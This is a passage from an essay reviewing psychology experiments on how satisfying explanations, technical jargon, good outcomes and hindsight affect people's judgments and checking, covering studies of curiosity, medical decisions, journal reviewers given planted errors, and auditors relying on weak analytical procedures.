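That illusion concerns what people think they already know. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, studied how satisfied people are with an explanation they have just read. Across five studies with 1,629 adults in the United States, satisfaction was closely related to how much people thought they had learned, but only weakly and unreliably to how much they had actually learned. In two of the studies, scores on a multiple-choice test did not predict satisfaction. In one of these, 320 people also rewrote explanations from memory, and they had been slightly more satisfied by the ones they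 reproduced more faithfully. In a further study, with 525 people, this relationship held for good explanations but not for bad ones, such as circular explanations. The multiple-choice test was crude. It had four questions per explanation and people were not tested beforehand, so scores may partly reflect what they already knew.

The study with 525 people also tested details that sounded deeper but that experts judged to explain nothing more, such as neuroscience in an explanation of a psychological effect. These details made the explanations slightly more satisfying and made people think they had learned more about the question, but did not improve recall. In the statistical analysis, people's belief that they had learned something relevant accounted for the whole gain in satisfaction.

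In the last study, 204 people took a sham test. Half were told that it could predict which explanations they would learn from, and the researchers then labelled explanations "high learning" or "low learning" at random. People found explanations with the "high" label more satisfying, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For the other half, the labels supposedly predicted satisfaction, and a "high" label made people think they had learned more. Satisfaction and the sense of having learned therefore seem to increase each other. A control question, about whether the explanation reminded people of a film or television show, checked whether they were simply choosing higher numbers. The learning labels did not affect the answers to it, although some people may still have given the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. Liquin and Lombrozo conclude that satisfaction guides people towards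 explanations from which they think they are learning, whether or not they are. The sham test is the most useful of the five studies for Nguyen's argument, because labels that carried no information about the explanations still made them more satisfying.

Technical vocabulary can do the same outside the laboratory. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. In the first three, participants read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why scented candles cause bladder cancer. For the candles, the circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. Other explanations gave part of the mechanism or all of its main steps. The researchers either added jargon, such as "base excision repair", or replaced ordinary words with it.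 The table gives the average change from the plain version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Use of jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not reliable) |
| Circular | Replacing ordinary words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Partial | Added | −0.02 (not reliable) | −0.60 |
| Partial | Replacing ordinary words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.55 |
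| Complete | Replacing ordinary words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Replacing ordinary words with jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it also made those circular explanations harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that technical terms fill it. In later experiments, people reported fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. This happened even with invented words that couldn't have taught them any chemistry, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis".

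These results fit Nguyen's view that a feeling of understanding can be counterfeit, but they fit poorly with the idea that ease produces that feeling, because readers liked the circular explanations better in a version they found harder to follow. Satisfaction and clarity evidently differ somewhat, so an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

The effect shrank when people had to use the explanation. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a question that required the missing mechanism, and rated the explanation again. Cruz and Lombrozo's estimates imply that jargon's advantage in circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.54. Nearly half of this drop came from higher ratings of the plain version, and noticing a gap in an explanation doesn't explain why people would rate it higher. In another experiment, people wrote their own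 explanations, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5, mostly because they became less satisfied with the version containing jargon. A short test can therefore correct part of the illusion. But the researchers imposed the test, and Nguyen's hypothesis is about whether satisfied people would bother to test themselves.

### Whether satisfied readers lose curiosity

In an earlier conference paper, *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo asked whether a satisfying explanation halts inquiry or promotes it. In their first study, 159 adults rated their curiosity about questions from a children's reference book, such as why some stars explode, and then read and rated the answers. People were somewhat more satisfied with answers to questions that had made them curious.

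The second study, with 171 adults, added follow-up questions that other people had written after reading the same answers. Participants were more curious about these questions when the answer had satisfied them more, the opposite of what we would expect if satisfaction halted inquiry. An extra standard deviation of satisfaction went with 0.22 standard deviations more curiosity, and allowing for their interest in the topic and knowledge of it barely changed the figure. Liquin and Lombrozo concluded that satisfaction encouraged inquiry, at least in this setting, but added that people might still lose interest in the original question while becoming curious about related ones.

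The 2022 paper tested that possibility. Each of 396 adults read one textbook answer to a question such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons. They rated their curiosity about the question before and after reading the answer, and then their curiosity about three related questions and three on a topic they had not read about.

Curiosity about the original question fell by about half a standard deviation once people had an answer, which is some evidence that explanations end inquiry. The other results are evidence against satisfaction being the cause of that drop. People who found the answer more satisfying did not lose more curiosity than the others. Afterwards, they were more curious than the others about the original question, related questions and, to a lesser extent, unrelated ones.

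The change in curiosity deserves more weight than these positive associations. Each person rated only one answer, so anyone who gives high ratings to everything would have seemed both satisfied and curious, even about an unrelated topic. Measuring the change compares people with themselves, which removes much of this bias. Liquin and Lombrozo also suggest another reason for the positive associations, that a good answer makes people expect more good answers from the same source. The estimated effect of satisfaction on the change in curiosity was 0.06, in the opposite direction to stopping, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.16. This interval is compatible with only a very small stopping effect among answers like these.

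But the answers were all textbook explanations. Liquin and Lombrozo review studies of children that compared explanations with replies that explained nothing. In one, preschoolers were less likely to repeat a question after an adult had explained the matter. In another, children asked for further information more often when they thought an answer was incomplete. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that anything people recognise as an explanation may reduce their curiosity about the original question, and that greater satisfaction adds little further effect. This would be compatible with Nguyen's view, since a false account would then only need to pass as an explanation, and a circular one full of jargon might.

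### Following up an explanation and testing it

Someone who asks a follow-up question has often accepted the answer, while a child who repeats a question may be rejecting it. In the first of the 2022 studies, with 184 adults, one answer explained why dinosaurs swallowed stones, and a follow-up question was what percentage of the stomach the stones took up. A reader could be eager to know that without doubting the explanation. To test the explanation, the reader would have to ask something else, such as how anyone knows that dinosaurs swallowed the stones.

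Curiosity about a topic can rise while willingness to test the explanation falls. This might happen to the conspiracy theorists Nguyen describes. Their theory helps them explain each new event, so they always have more to look into, but they don't examine the theory itself. Nguyen claims that people stop inquiring into whatever seems clear to them, which is consistent with greater curiosity about related questions. Liquin and Lombrozo's results on follow-up questions are evidence against the broader claim that people lose interest in a subject once they have a satisfying explanation.

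Curiosity also doesn't reliably show how much effort a person will make. *More time and effort, same curiosity* reports three experiments in which 419 people considered trivia questions whose answers would take either little or much time and effort to get. The time and effort required affected whether people chose to seek the answers but not how curious they said they were. Testing an explanation usually takes effort too, so people might say they are as curious as before and still not test it.

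Cruz and Lombrozo came closer to measuring willingness to test. After each explanation, participants rated how much they agreed that they would like an expert's advice before deciding whether it was true. Jargon made them want this advice more in the first three experiments, including the one in which jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. This is more direct evidence against Nguyen's hypothesis than the follow-up questions are, because participants wanted help judging the explanation itself.

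Still, agreeing with such a statement takes no effort, and nobody had to find an expert. After reading each explanation, participants first rated how "jargony" it was, which may have reminded them that they lacked expertise. Average satisfaction and average desire for advice also rose together, but this doesn't show that the most satisfied readers were the ones who most wanted advice. Cruz and Lombrozo welcome the greater deference to experts, since laypeople can seldom judge such explanations alone. They also warn that jargon in AI systems' answers may lead people to stop looking for information too early, although participants in their own study wanted more expert advice after reading jargon.

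A better test would make one flawed explanation more satisfying for some readers than for others, then let everyone spend time or money on a source that could expose the flaw. Liquin and Lombrozo's random labels could be used to vary how satisfying the explanation is, but they collected only ratings in that study. The experiment would also have to vary whether readers knew of a success. In all these studies, people read explanations of things they had little reason to doubt, so the results cannot show whether a good outcome makes an explanation more satisfying or makes readers less inclined to test it.

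## Judging a decision after learning how it turned out

An experimenter can test how a good result affects people's judgment by keeping a decision the same and changing only its outcome. Baron and Hershey did this with the bypass operation described earlier. Allowing for the 8% risk of death, the patient would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation and ten without it, so operating looks like a defensible choice. They chose 8% after pilot work because it made the decision seem difficult.

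In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). The instructions told them to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it. A physician's decision to operate on a man averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the successful version averaged 0.70 points higher. Students rated both versions equally in 46% of pairs, preferred the success in 44% and preferred the failure in 9%. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

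### Ruling out innocent explanations

The 29 participants in the fourth experiment read that hospital staff performed the operation, that the physician could not choose which of them did it, and that the physician knew nothing relevant that participants did not. These details were included so that a patient's death would not suggest that the physician had operated badly or had known something the questionnaire left out. Good outcomes still raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, and forecasts of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

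The third experiment used gambles instead of medical decisions, each settled by a fair roulette wheel so that nobody could have inside knowledge. In one, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Forty participants rated his decision to gamble on the same 60-point scale, giving it an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected ratings when he took the certain $200, a choice they rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

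Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. For example, a death on the operating table would draw attention to the risk of surgery. In their second experiment, 41 people rated both the decisions and the importance of arguments on each side. When a physician chose surgery and the patient lived, they gave relatively more weight to the arguments for operating. This shift did not appear when the patient made the choice, or in decisions about diagnostic tests, although the outcome still changed how people rated those decisions. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that attention explains at most part of the outcome's effect.

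### Whether people think outcomes should count

Most participants who gave an opinion in Baron and Hershey's 1988 study thought that outcomes should not count. Near the end of the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said they should ignore it and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured successes, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

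In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome was relevant to the ratings, so the effects reported above come from people who rejected considering it. Among the minority who defended considering the outcome, some thought it was unavoidable and therefore acceptable. Others treated luck as a lasting trait, so that a good result showed that "the physician has good luck with his decisions".

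In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their main predictions in advance. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about the death rate and the result correctly before rating the decision. When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are much larger than those in the original experiment, perhaps because each person saw only one version and so could not repeat a rating they had given to the other.

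This time, however, most people thought that outcomes should count. The four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Only 44 people chose one of the two lowest answers. They still rated successes 0.64 standard deviations higher, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

It is unclear why the two sets of participants disagreed. Aiyer and colleagues asked for the rating first, so people may have been defending what they had just done. They may also have used "good decision" in the everyday sense of a decision that worked. Either way, the larger experiment weakens the claim that people violate their own standards when they judge by outcomes, because the remaining evidence for it comes from 44 people and the small samples of 1988. The participants' ratings still show outcome bias, which doesn't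 depend on what evaluators think they should do.

In a still larger survey, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the bypass case to 2,058 people in the United States. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after the patient's death. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. But the risk of death was 8% in the successful version and 2% in the fatal one, so participants were not judging the same decision. The physician whose patient died got the lower rating despite making the safer choice, which is good evidence that outcomes influence people. Because the risks differed, however, the gap of 0.78 does not measure the size of that influence.

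Toubia and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulate each participant's answers using that person's other survey responses. All the simulated participants approved of the operation, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two outcomes.

As Aiyer and colleagues point out, none of these versions of the bypass case included a group that rated the decision without learning the result. A gap between the ratings after success and after failure could therefore mean that success raises ratings, that failure lowers them, or both. The first possibility is the one that bears on whether people accept good results uncritically, and the bypass ratings cannot separate it from the second.

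### How a known outcome comes to look inevitable

A person can show outcome bias without hindsight bias, which concerns how probable the outcome seemed, or hindsight bias without outcome bias. For example, someone may accept that a lottery ticket had one chance in a million and still call the winner wise for buying it. Someone else may insist that a flood was bound to happen and blame nobody for it.

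The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true. Each group was given a different ending, so three of them were misinformed. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four endings based on the passage. One set of results for the Gurkha war follows.

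| Ending | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate by those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He called the tendency "creeping determinism".

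Higher estimates may be justified, since a Gurkha victory is some evidence about how such wars tend to go. Fischhoff's second experiment ruled out this justification by asking 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had not known. For the case of a therapy patient called George, which again had four possible endings, the four groups' estimates for the ending each had been told to disregard add up to 155%, when they should have come to about 100%. But for the Gurkha war the same sum is only 105%, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error.

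In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who had read an ending overestimated, by an average of 8.7 points, how likely it had seemed to the others. An evaluator with this bias would think that a decision-maker should have foreseen a failure, or foresaw a success, when the evidence at the time did not favor either outcome.

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit the ending together with everything else they know about the event, which changes what the earlier facts seem to mean. His participants' ratings of those facts support this. The passage on the Gurkha war mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Participants rated the relevance of this detail on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.78 among readers who thought the British had won, 4.28 among those given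 no ending and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. The first group presumably saw it as the start of a recovery. Once readers have made that connection, they find it hard to imagine the war going differently, and because they make the connection without noticeable effort, they also find it hard to undo.

Fischhoff also considered other explanations. People may reason backwards from the outcome and overlook other ways events could have gone, much as someone solving a maze from the exit misses the wrong turns. Or they may start by treating the outcome as certain and then not lower their estimate enough. Whichever is right, knowing the outcome seems to make reasons easier to find. In the third experiment, students who knew an outcome gave more reasons for their estimates than those who did not. An evaluator who knows that a project succeeded may therefore be able to come up with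 a believable explanation without help from the people who ran it.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that success and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 attempt found no statistically significant difference, which by itself is weak evidence that there was none. The large replication deserves more weight, but the size of the effect is evidently uncertain.

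If a known outcome looks inevitable because people have made sense of it, then making sense of a different outcome should weaken that impression. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in 1977, using descriptions of experiments with two possible results. Some participants learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely later trials were to repeat it. Others made the same estimate for each possible result, supposing that the first trial had produced it. A first result is legitimate evidence about later ones, and the supposition let both groups use it. Those who had been told the result were still more confident that it would recur. Having people also explain how the opposite result could have come about reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. FORRT lists one replication of the basic effect, by Chen and colleagues with 608 people, who found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

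### From probability to blame

Baron and Hershey gave their participants the odds, but evaluators outside the laboratory seldom have them in writing, so hindsight bias can add to outcome bias. Kneer and Skoczeń traced how this happens in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*.

Five of the experiments concerned a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the money meant for temporary barriers on new kitchens for the workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses at night, killing a worker and his two children. Participants who read the fatal ending thought that a flood had been more likely, by 0.66 standard deviations, and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year.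 They also judged her more negligent, by 0.61 standard deviations, and more blameworthy, by 0.70.

Kneer and Skoczeń propose that these judgments form a chain. The deaths make the flood seem more foreseeable, ignoring a foreseeable flood looks negligent, and negligence deserves blame. The last two steps are reasonable, so one distorted estimate can lead to an unfair verdict even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. After they controlled for participants' judgments of what she had reason to expect and how negligent she was, the outcome no longer had a reliable direct effect on blame. But this analysis shows only that the answers are correlated, and everyone answered the questions in the same order, with probability first. To establish causation, the researchers had to change participants' probability judgments.

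In a further experiment, participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The two groups then gave similar estimates of the probability, and their ratings of negligence no longer differed reliably. The gap in blame fell to 0.38 standard deviations, a little over half its earlier size. Part of the effect on blame therefore seems to come from perceived probability and some from something else, which is consistent with Baron and Hershey's results. More than half the participants still put the chance above 5%, which suggests that evaluators do not simply adopt the probability they are given.

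The researchers also tried less direct remedies. The table gives the gap between the fatal and harmless endings under each, in standard deviations.

| What participants did or read | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which had happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
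| Read one ending and the expert's estimate | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Judged two farmers side by side, one with each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Estimating the chance beforehand did not reliably reduce the effect on blame when Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those for a second story, about a man who speeds through a usually deserted junction to test a repaired car. Reading both endings did reduce it, as did hearing from the expert. The result for reading both endings fits Slovic and Fischhoff's finding, although participants only read about the alternative and did not have to explain it. Kneer and Skoczeń also cite an earlier study in which explaining hindsight bias to people did not reduce it.

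The side-by-side comparison mainly tested whether the effect is a bias at all. About 80% of participants gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and more than 60% blamed them equally. So when people can see both cases, most seem to agree that the outcome should not affect either judgment. This partly restores the claim that Aiyer and colleagues' survey had weakened, at least for probability and blame. But about half the participants thought the farmer whose workers died deserved a different punishment, even though the two had behaved identically. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people regard outcomes as relevant to punishment, perhaps because punishment serves purposes such as deterrence.

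### Ratings are not checks

None of these experiments measured checking. Participants had no way to ask the physician for the patient's notes or look up the river's history. Most of the cases also gave no rationale to test. The bypass case describes the patient's condition and the odds but not why the physician chose to operate, and the flood case gives no reason for Ms Russel's belief that there will be no flood.

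Fischhoff suggested that hindsight might weaken checking. He argued that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them subject their beliefs to very weak tests and find little reason to change them. His data contain only a hint about how people treat the evidence. In two versions of his first experiment, readers who knew an ending reported relying less on the passage, and more on outside knowledge, than readers who did not. But these were self-reports, and the passages were about wars, riots and therapy patients, with nobody citing a success as evidence of their own competence.

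Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment came closest to measuring whether people give up oversight after a success. They asked 111 students to imagine being paired with a classmate who picks a deck of cards for both of them. Each wins $20 if the card drawn is red. One deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, has an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate draws from the mystery deck, returns the card, and then switches to the ordinary deck. The classmate either wins both times or loses both times.

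The loser made the better decision. If every composition of the mystery deck was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card raises the chance of another red from that deck to about two-thirds, so it is a mistake to switch to an even chance. After a black card, switching is correct. Participants said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They answered before and after learning of the classmate's choices. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

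Because everyone gave a starting point, this experiment offers some evidence that success itself increases trust, which the bypass ratings could not provide. But participants gave that starting point before they knew anything about the classmate's choices, so some of the change may be a reaction to the choices rather than the winnings. Letting someone else decide is also different from failing to check their decision. The money was imaginary. The classmate never gave a reason for choosing either deck, so participants had no explanation to check.

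## Checking less after a welcome result: medical tests, journal reviews and audits

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a bogus medical test and recorded how much they checked the result. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip, which was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some people believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to test themselves again.

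In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. They could stop once they had decided. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has described this as a difference in standards, with people asking whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

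### Surprise as a reason to retest

Most people who feel well expect a medical test to confirm it. A 2003 follow-up study by Ditto and colleagues found that unfavourable results were also less expected than favourable ones. People may therefore have retested because the result surprised them, which is often a good reason to retest.

Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have a deficiency and that a test is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the person has it. Bad results will go to 45 of the 50 people with the deficiency and 95 of the 950 without it. So 95 of the 140 bad results are wrong (68%), compared with only 5 of the 860 good results (0.6%). Even someone who didn't care which result they got would have far more reason to repeat the test after a bad result than after a good one.

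Surprise could therefore explain why people retest more after bad news, but it is unclear how much of the difference it explains, because the bad news was both unwelcome and unexpected. Asking people how surprised they were doesn't separate the two, since someone who dreads a result may call it surprising for that reason. An experimenter could separate them by making bad news likely, for instance by telling people that most of those with their family history have the deficiency. If people still retested mainly after bad news, they would be showing a preference for good news. The experiment with the student has the same problem, because people who like someone may also expect him to be clever.

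### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Reviewers for scientific journals have less at stake than a patient, and editors ask them to check the work. In a trial published in 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues tested whether a study's main finding affects how well reviewers check it. They wrote two versions of a report on a fictional, well-designed medical trial and planted errors in both. One version reported a difference on the trial's main measure, and the other reported none. Two orthopaedics journals sent 238 reviewers one version each, chosen at random, and 210 returned a review.

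| | Version with a positive finding | Version with no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the identical methods sections | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Science News' *Journal bias* describes the buzz in the hall when Leopold presented the results to a congress on peer review in Vancouver. The difference in recommendations is the easiest to defend, because a treatment that works may be more useful to readers than one that doesn't, and a reviewer may fairly consider that. It is harder to justify scoring the same methods differently, and the errors were present in both versions.

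Neither group caught many of the planted errors. An average of 0.41 means that at least 59% of the reviewers who saw the positive finding reported none of them. Among those who saw the version reporting no difference, at least 15% reported none. The positive finding roughly halved the detection rate, but an editor could not have relied on these reviewers to catch mistakes in either version.

Reviewers have some reason to be more sceptical of a null result. Sloppy measurement tends to obscure real differences between treatments, so when a trial finds no difference, a reviewer can reasonably ask whether its methods were good enough to detect one. But other flaws create differences that don't exist, and a reviewer who checks less after a positive finding will miss those. Reviewers therefore have more reason to look for different flaws in null and positive results than to check positive results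 less carefully.

The number of errors reported is also an imperfect measure of checking. A reviewer who has decided to recommend publication may notice a small mistake and not mention it, while one arguing for rejection will list everything. Because every reviewer saw either the positive or the null finding, the trial cannot show whether the positive finding made reviewers more lenient or the null finding made them stricter.

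An older and much smaller experiment, Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), did include reviewers who saw no results. Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers from a journal of behavioural psychology and got reviews from 67. The manuscript described an invented study of whether rewarding young children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Critics of behavioural methods said it does, and most behaviourists denied it. Mahoney presumed that the reviewers shared the behaviourist view. He gave one group results that supported this view and another group the same graph with the labels on two curves swapped, so that the results contradicted it.

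The most interesting measure came from a typing error. The manuscript said that the study had divided eight children at random into groups of three, which is impossible. Mahoney had missed the error, and he later checked which reviewers had pointed it out. The reviewers had also rated the methods and made a recommendation, on scales that he scored from 0 to 6.

| What reviewers saw | Pointed out the mistake | Methods | Recommendation |
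|---|---|---|---|
| Results that supported their view | 3 of 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Results that contradicted it | 10 of 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 5 of 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, with a discussion that supported their view | 7 of 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, with a discussion that contradicted it | 4 of 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Reviewers who disliked the results were nearly three times as likely to point out the mistake as those who liked them (ten of 14 compared with three of 12), though with groups this small, the difference only just reaches statistical significance. One who disliked them found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin", while one who liked them found little to criticise in the same procedure. *Can you trust the published literature?*, a textbook chapter, goes a little further and says that reviewers accepted the methods without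 question when the results were positive, but three of those reviewers did point out the mistake.

Reviewers who saw no results made recommendations about as favourable as those of reviewers who saw welcome results, and they caught the mistake only slightly more often. Most of the gap between welcome and unwelcome results therefore seems to come from extra severity towards unwelcome ones. However, everyone who saw results also saw a table with data for 12 children, which was a second clue that eight was wrong. With that clue, the reviewers who saw no results would presumably have caught the mistake more often, so welcome results may have reduced checking too. Mahoney's numbers are too small to show whether they did.

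Mahoney's findings led him to suggest that referees might judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing the results. He also had doubts about this, because the reviewers hardly agreed about the methods. They had expected a correlation of about 0.69 between their ratings, but it was 0.03.

The discussion section of a paper is the closest thing to a rationale in these experiments, and Mahoney varied it separately. Two groups read ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them in one direction or the other. The interpretation had no reliable effect on any rating. Seven of thirteen reviewers caught the mistake when the discussion suited them, compared with four of fourteen when it didn't, but that difference could easily be chance. A welcome interpretation didn't reduce checking here, which may be because reviewers thought the ambiguous data worthless however they were interpreted.

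Evidence from outside these two experiments is weaker. A later, preregistered field experiment also sent reviewers dummy submissions. According to Discover, the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts and found no statistically significant difference between the publication rates of positive and negative studies. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with odds nearly twice as high. Publication rates are also an indirect measure of reviewers' checks, because an editor can overrule a reviewer who was too easily pleased.

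### Auditors and a weak test

Auditors often begin checking a company's accounts by estimating what a figure ought to be and comparing the estimate with the company's own number, which they call an analytical procedure. A crude estimate can match a wrong number by luck, so a match is only as reliable as the method behind the estimate. In 2000, an official US panel found that where auditors used these procedures as their main test, the procedures were too weak for that purpose about 20% of the time.

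Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, tested whether a welcome result makes a weak procedure look stronger. In their first experiment, 65 experienced auditors used a bank's loan balances at the start and end of the year and an average interest rate to estimate its interest income. This method is crude because loans and rates can change a good deal during the year. For some auditors, the estimate came within $146,200 of the bank's figure, well below the $525,000 that would count as a serious error. For the others, it was $792,300 away.

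Auditors rated the strength of the evidence from the crude procedure on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.9 when the estimate matched the bank's number and 2.9 when it didn't. They all then repeated the exercise with a better method that used quarterly figures for each type of loan. It pointed to a serious error in the bank's number. When they rated the crude procedure again, the average fell to 2.7 among auditors who had seen a match and barely changed, to 2.8, among the others.

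The researchers had also asked 68 other auditors which result they would rather see, and 56 said a match, mostly because it meant less work. So in an audit, a result can be welcome because it lets the auditor stop. That makes it especially hard to tell whether an auditor stopped because they judged the evidence good enough or because they wanted to be finished.

Surprise might again explain part of this, because auditors who first saw a match and then learned of a serious error had a reason to think less of the procedure that had missed it. Glover and colleagues therefore ran another session in which the better method also gave a match. The auditors still lowered their rating of the crude procedure, from 3.7 to 3.1, so they did not need an unpleasant surprise to see its weakness. But the drop was half as large as in the main experiment, which suggests that learning of the error had also lowered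 the ratings there, although the two sessions involved different auditors.

Glover and colleagues argue that the result of a procedure should not affect judgments of its strength. This is slightly too strict. Company accounts are usually about right, so a result that closely matches them is some evidence, though weak, that the method is accurate. But the auditors could see the whole calculation, so the match added little.

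In the second experiment, 84 auditors and 90 students used the crude method, and all of them got a match. Half were first asked to list at least one weakness in how the previous year's team had used the same procedure. Auditors who made the list rated the evidence 3.3 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who didn't. For students, the averages were 2.8 and 2.9. The researchers think the students lacked the knowledge the request was meant to prompt. The auditors evidently had that knowledge but didn't use it when the result gave them no reason to.

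These results measure how auditors rated the evidence, not how much they checked. But the case materials said that the audit team would do no detailed testing if the procedure provided adequate evidence, so an auditor who overrated a crude match could leave the error in the accounts.

### The client's explanation

When the figures don't match, the auditor usually asks the client why. The answer is often plausible and often true, but it comes from the people whose accounts are in question. Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality* explains that under US professional standards, such answers count as evidence but typically aren't enough on their own, and auditors must corroborate them. ASCPA's *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures* lists failure to corroborate them among the common deficiencies in audits.

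In Koonce's *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review* (1990), auditors considered an innocent explanation for a company's odd gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. Those who wrote down why the explanation might be right came to believe it more, and those who wrote down why it might be wrong came to believe it less. This resembles Slovic and Fischhoff's finding that explaining the opposite outcome weakens hindsight bias, but Koonce's auditors were making the kind of judgment they make at work. Koonce published further on explanation and counter-explanation in 1992.

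Some auditors did both tasks. Koonce had predicted that whichever task came first would have more influence, but there were hints in the data that the second did. If so, an auditor who argues against an explanation and then for it is more likely to accept a wrong one than an auditor who argues for it first. The auditors also found it harder to begin with the counter-argument. Koonce suggests that people may need to understand an explanation before they can make much use of objections to it.

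An auditor can write out why a cause is plausible without asking whether it is large enough to explain the change. Koonce and Urton Anderson later studied this question as the sufficiency of a cause. Suppose a company's gross margin has risen from 30% to 36% and the manager says that raw materials became cheaper. The auditor looks up the prices and finds that they fell by 4%. On every $100 of sales, costs have dropped from $70 to $64. If materials made up half the original costs, a 4% fall in their price saves $1.40 of that $6. The manager's explanation is true and relevant, but it leaves more than three-quarters of the change unexplained, so an auditor who checked only whether prices had fallen would still be misled.

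An explanation can also account for one odd figure but not the others. According to an article in the Journal of Accountancy, auditors may look at discrepancies one account at a time and so miss a pattern that would identify the error; if they don't find the right cause at that stage, they are unlikely to find it later.

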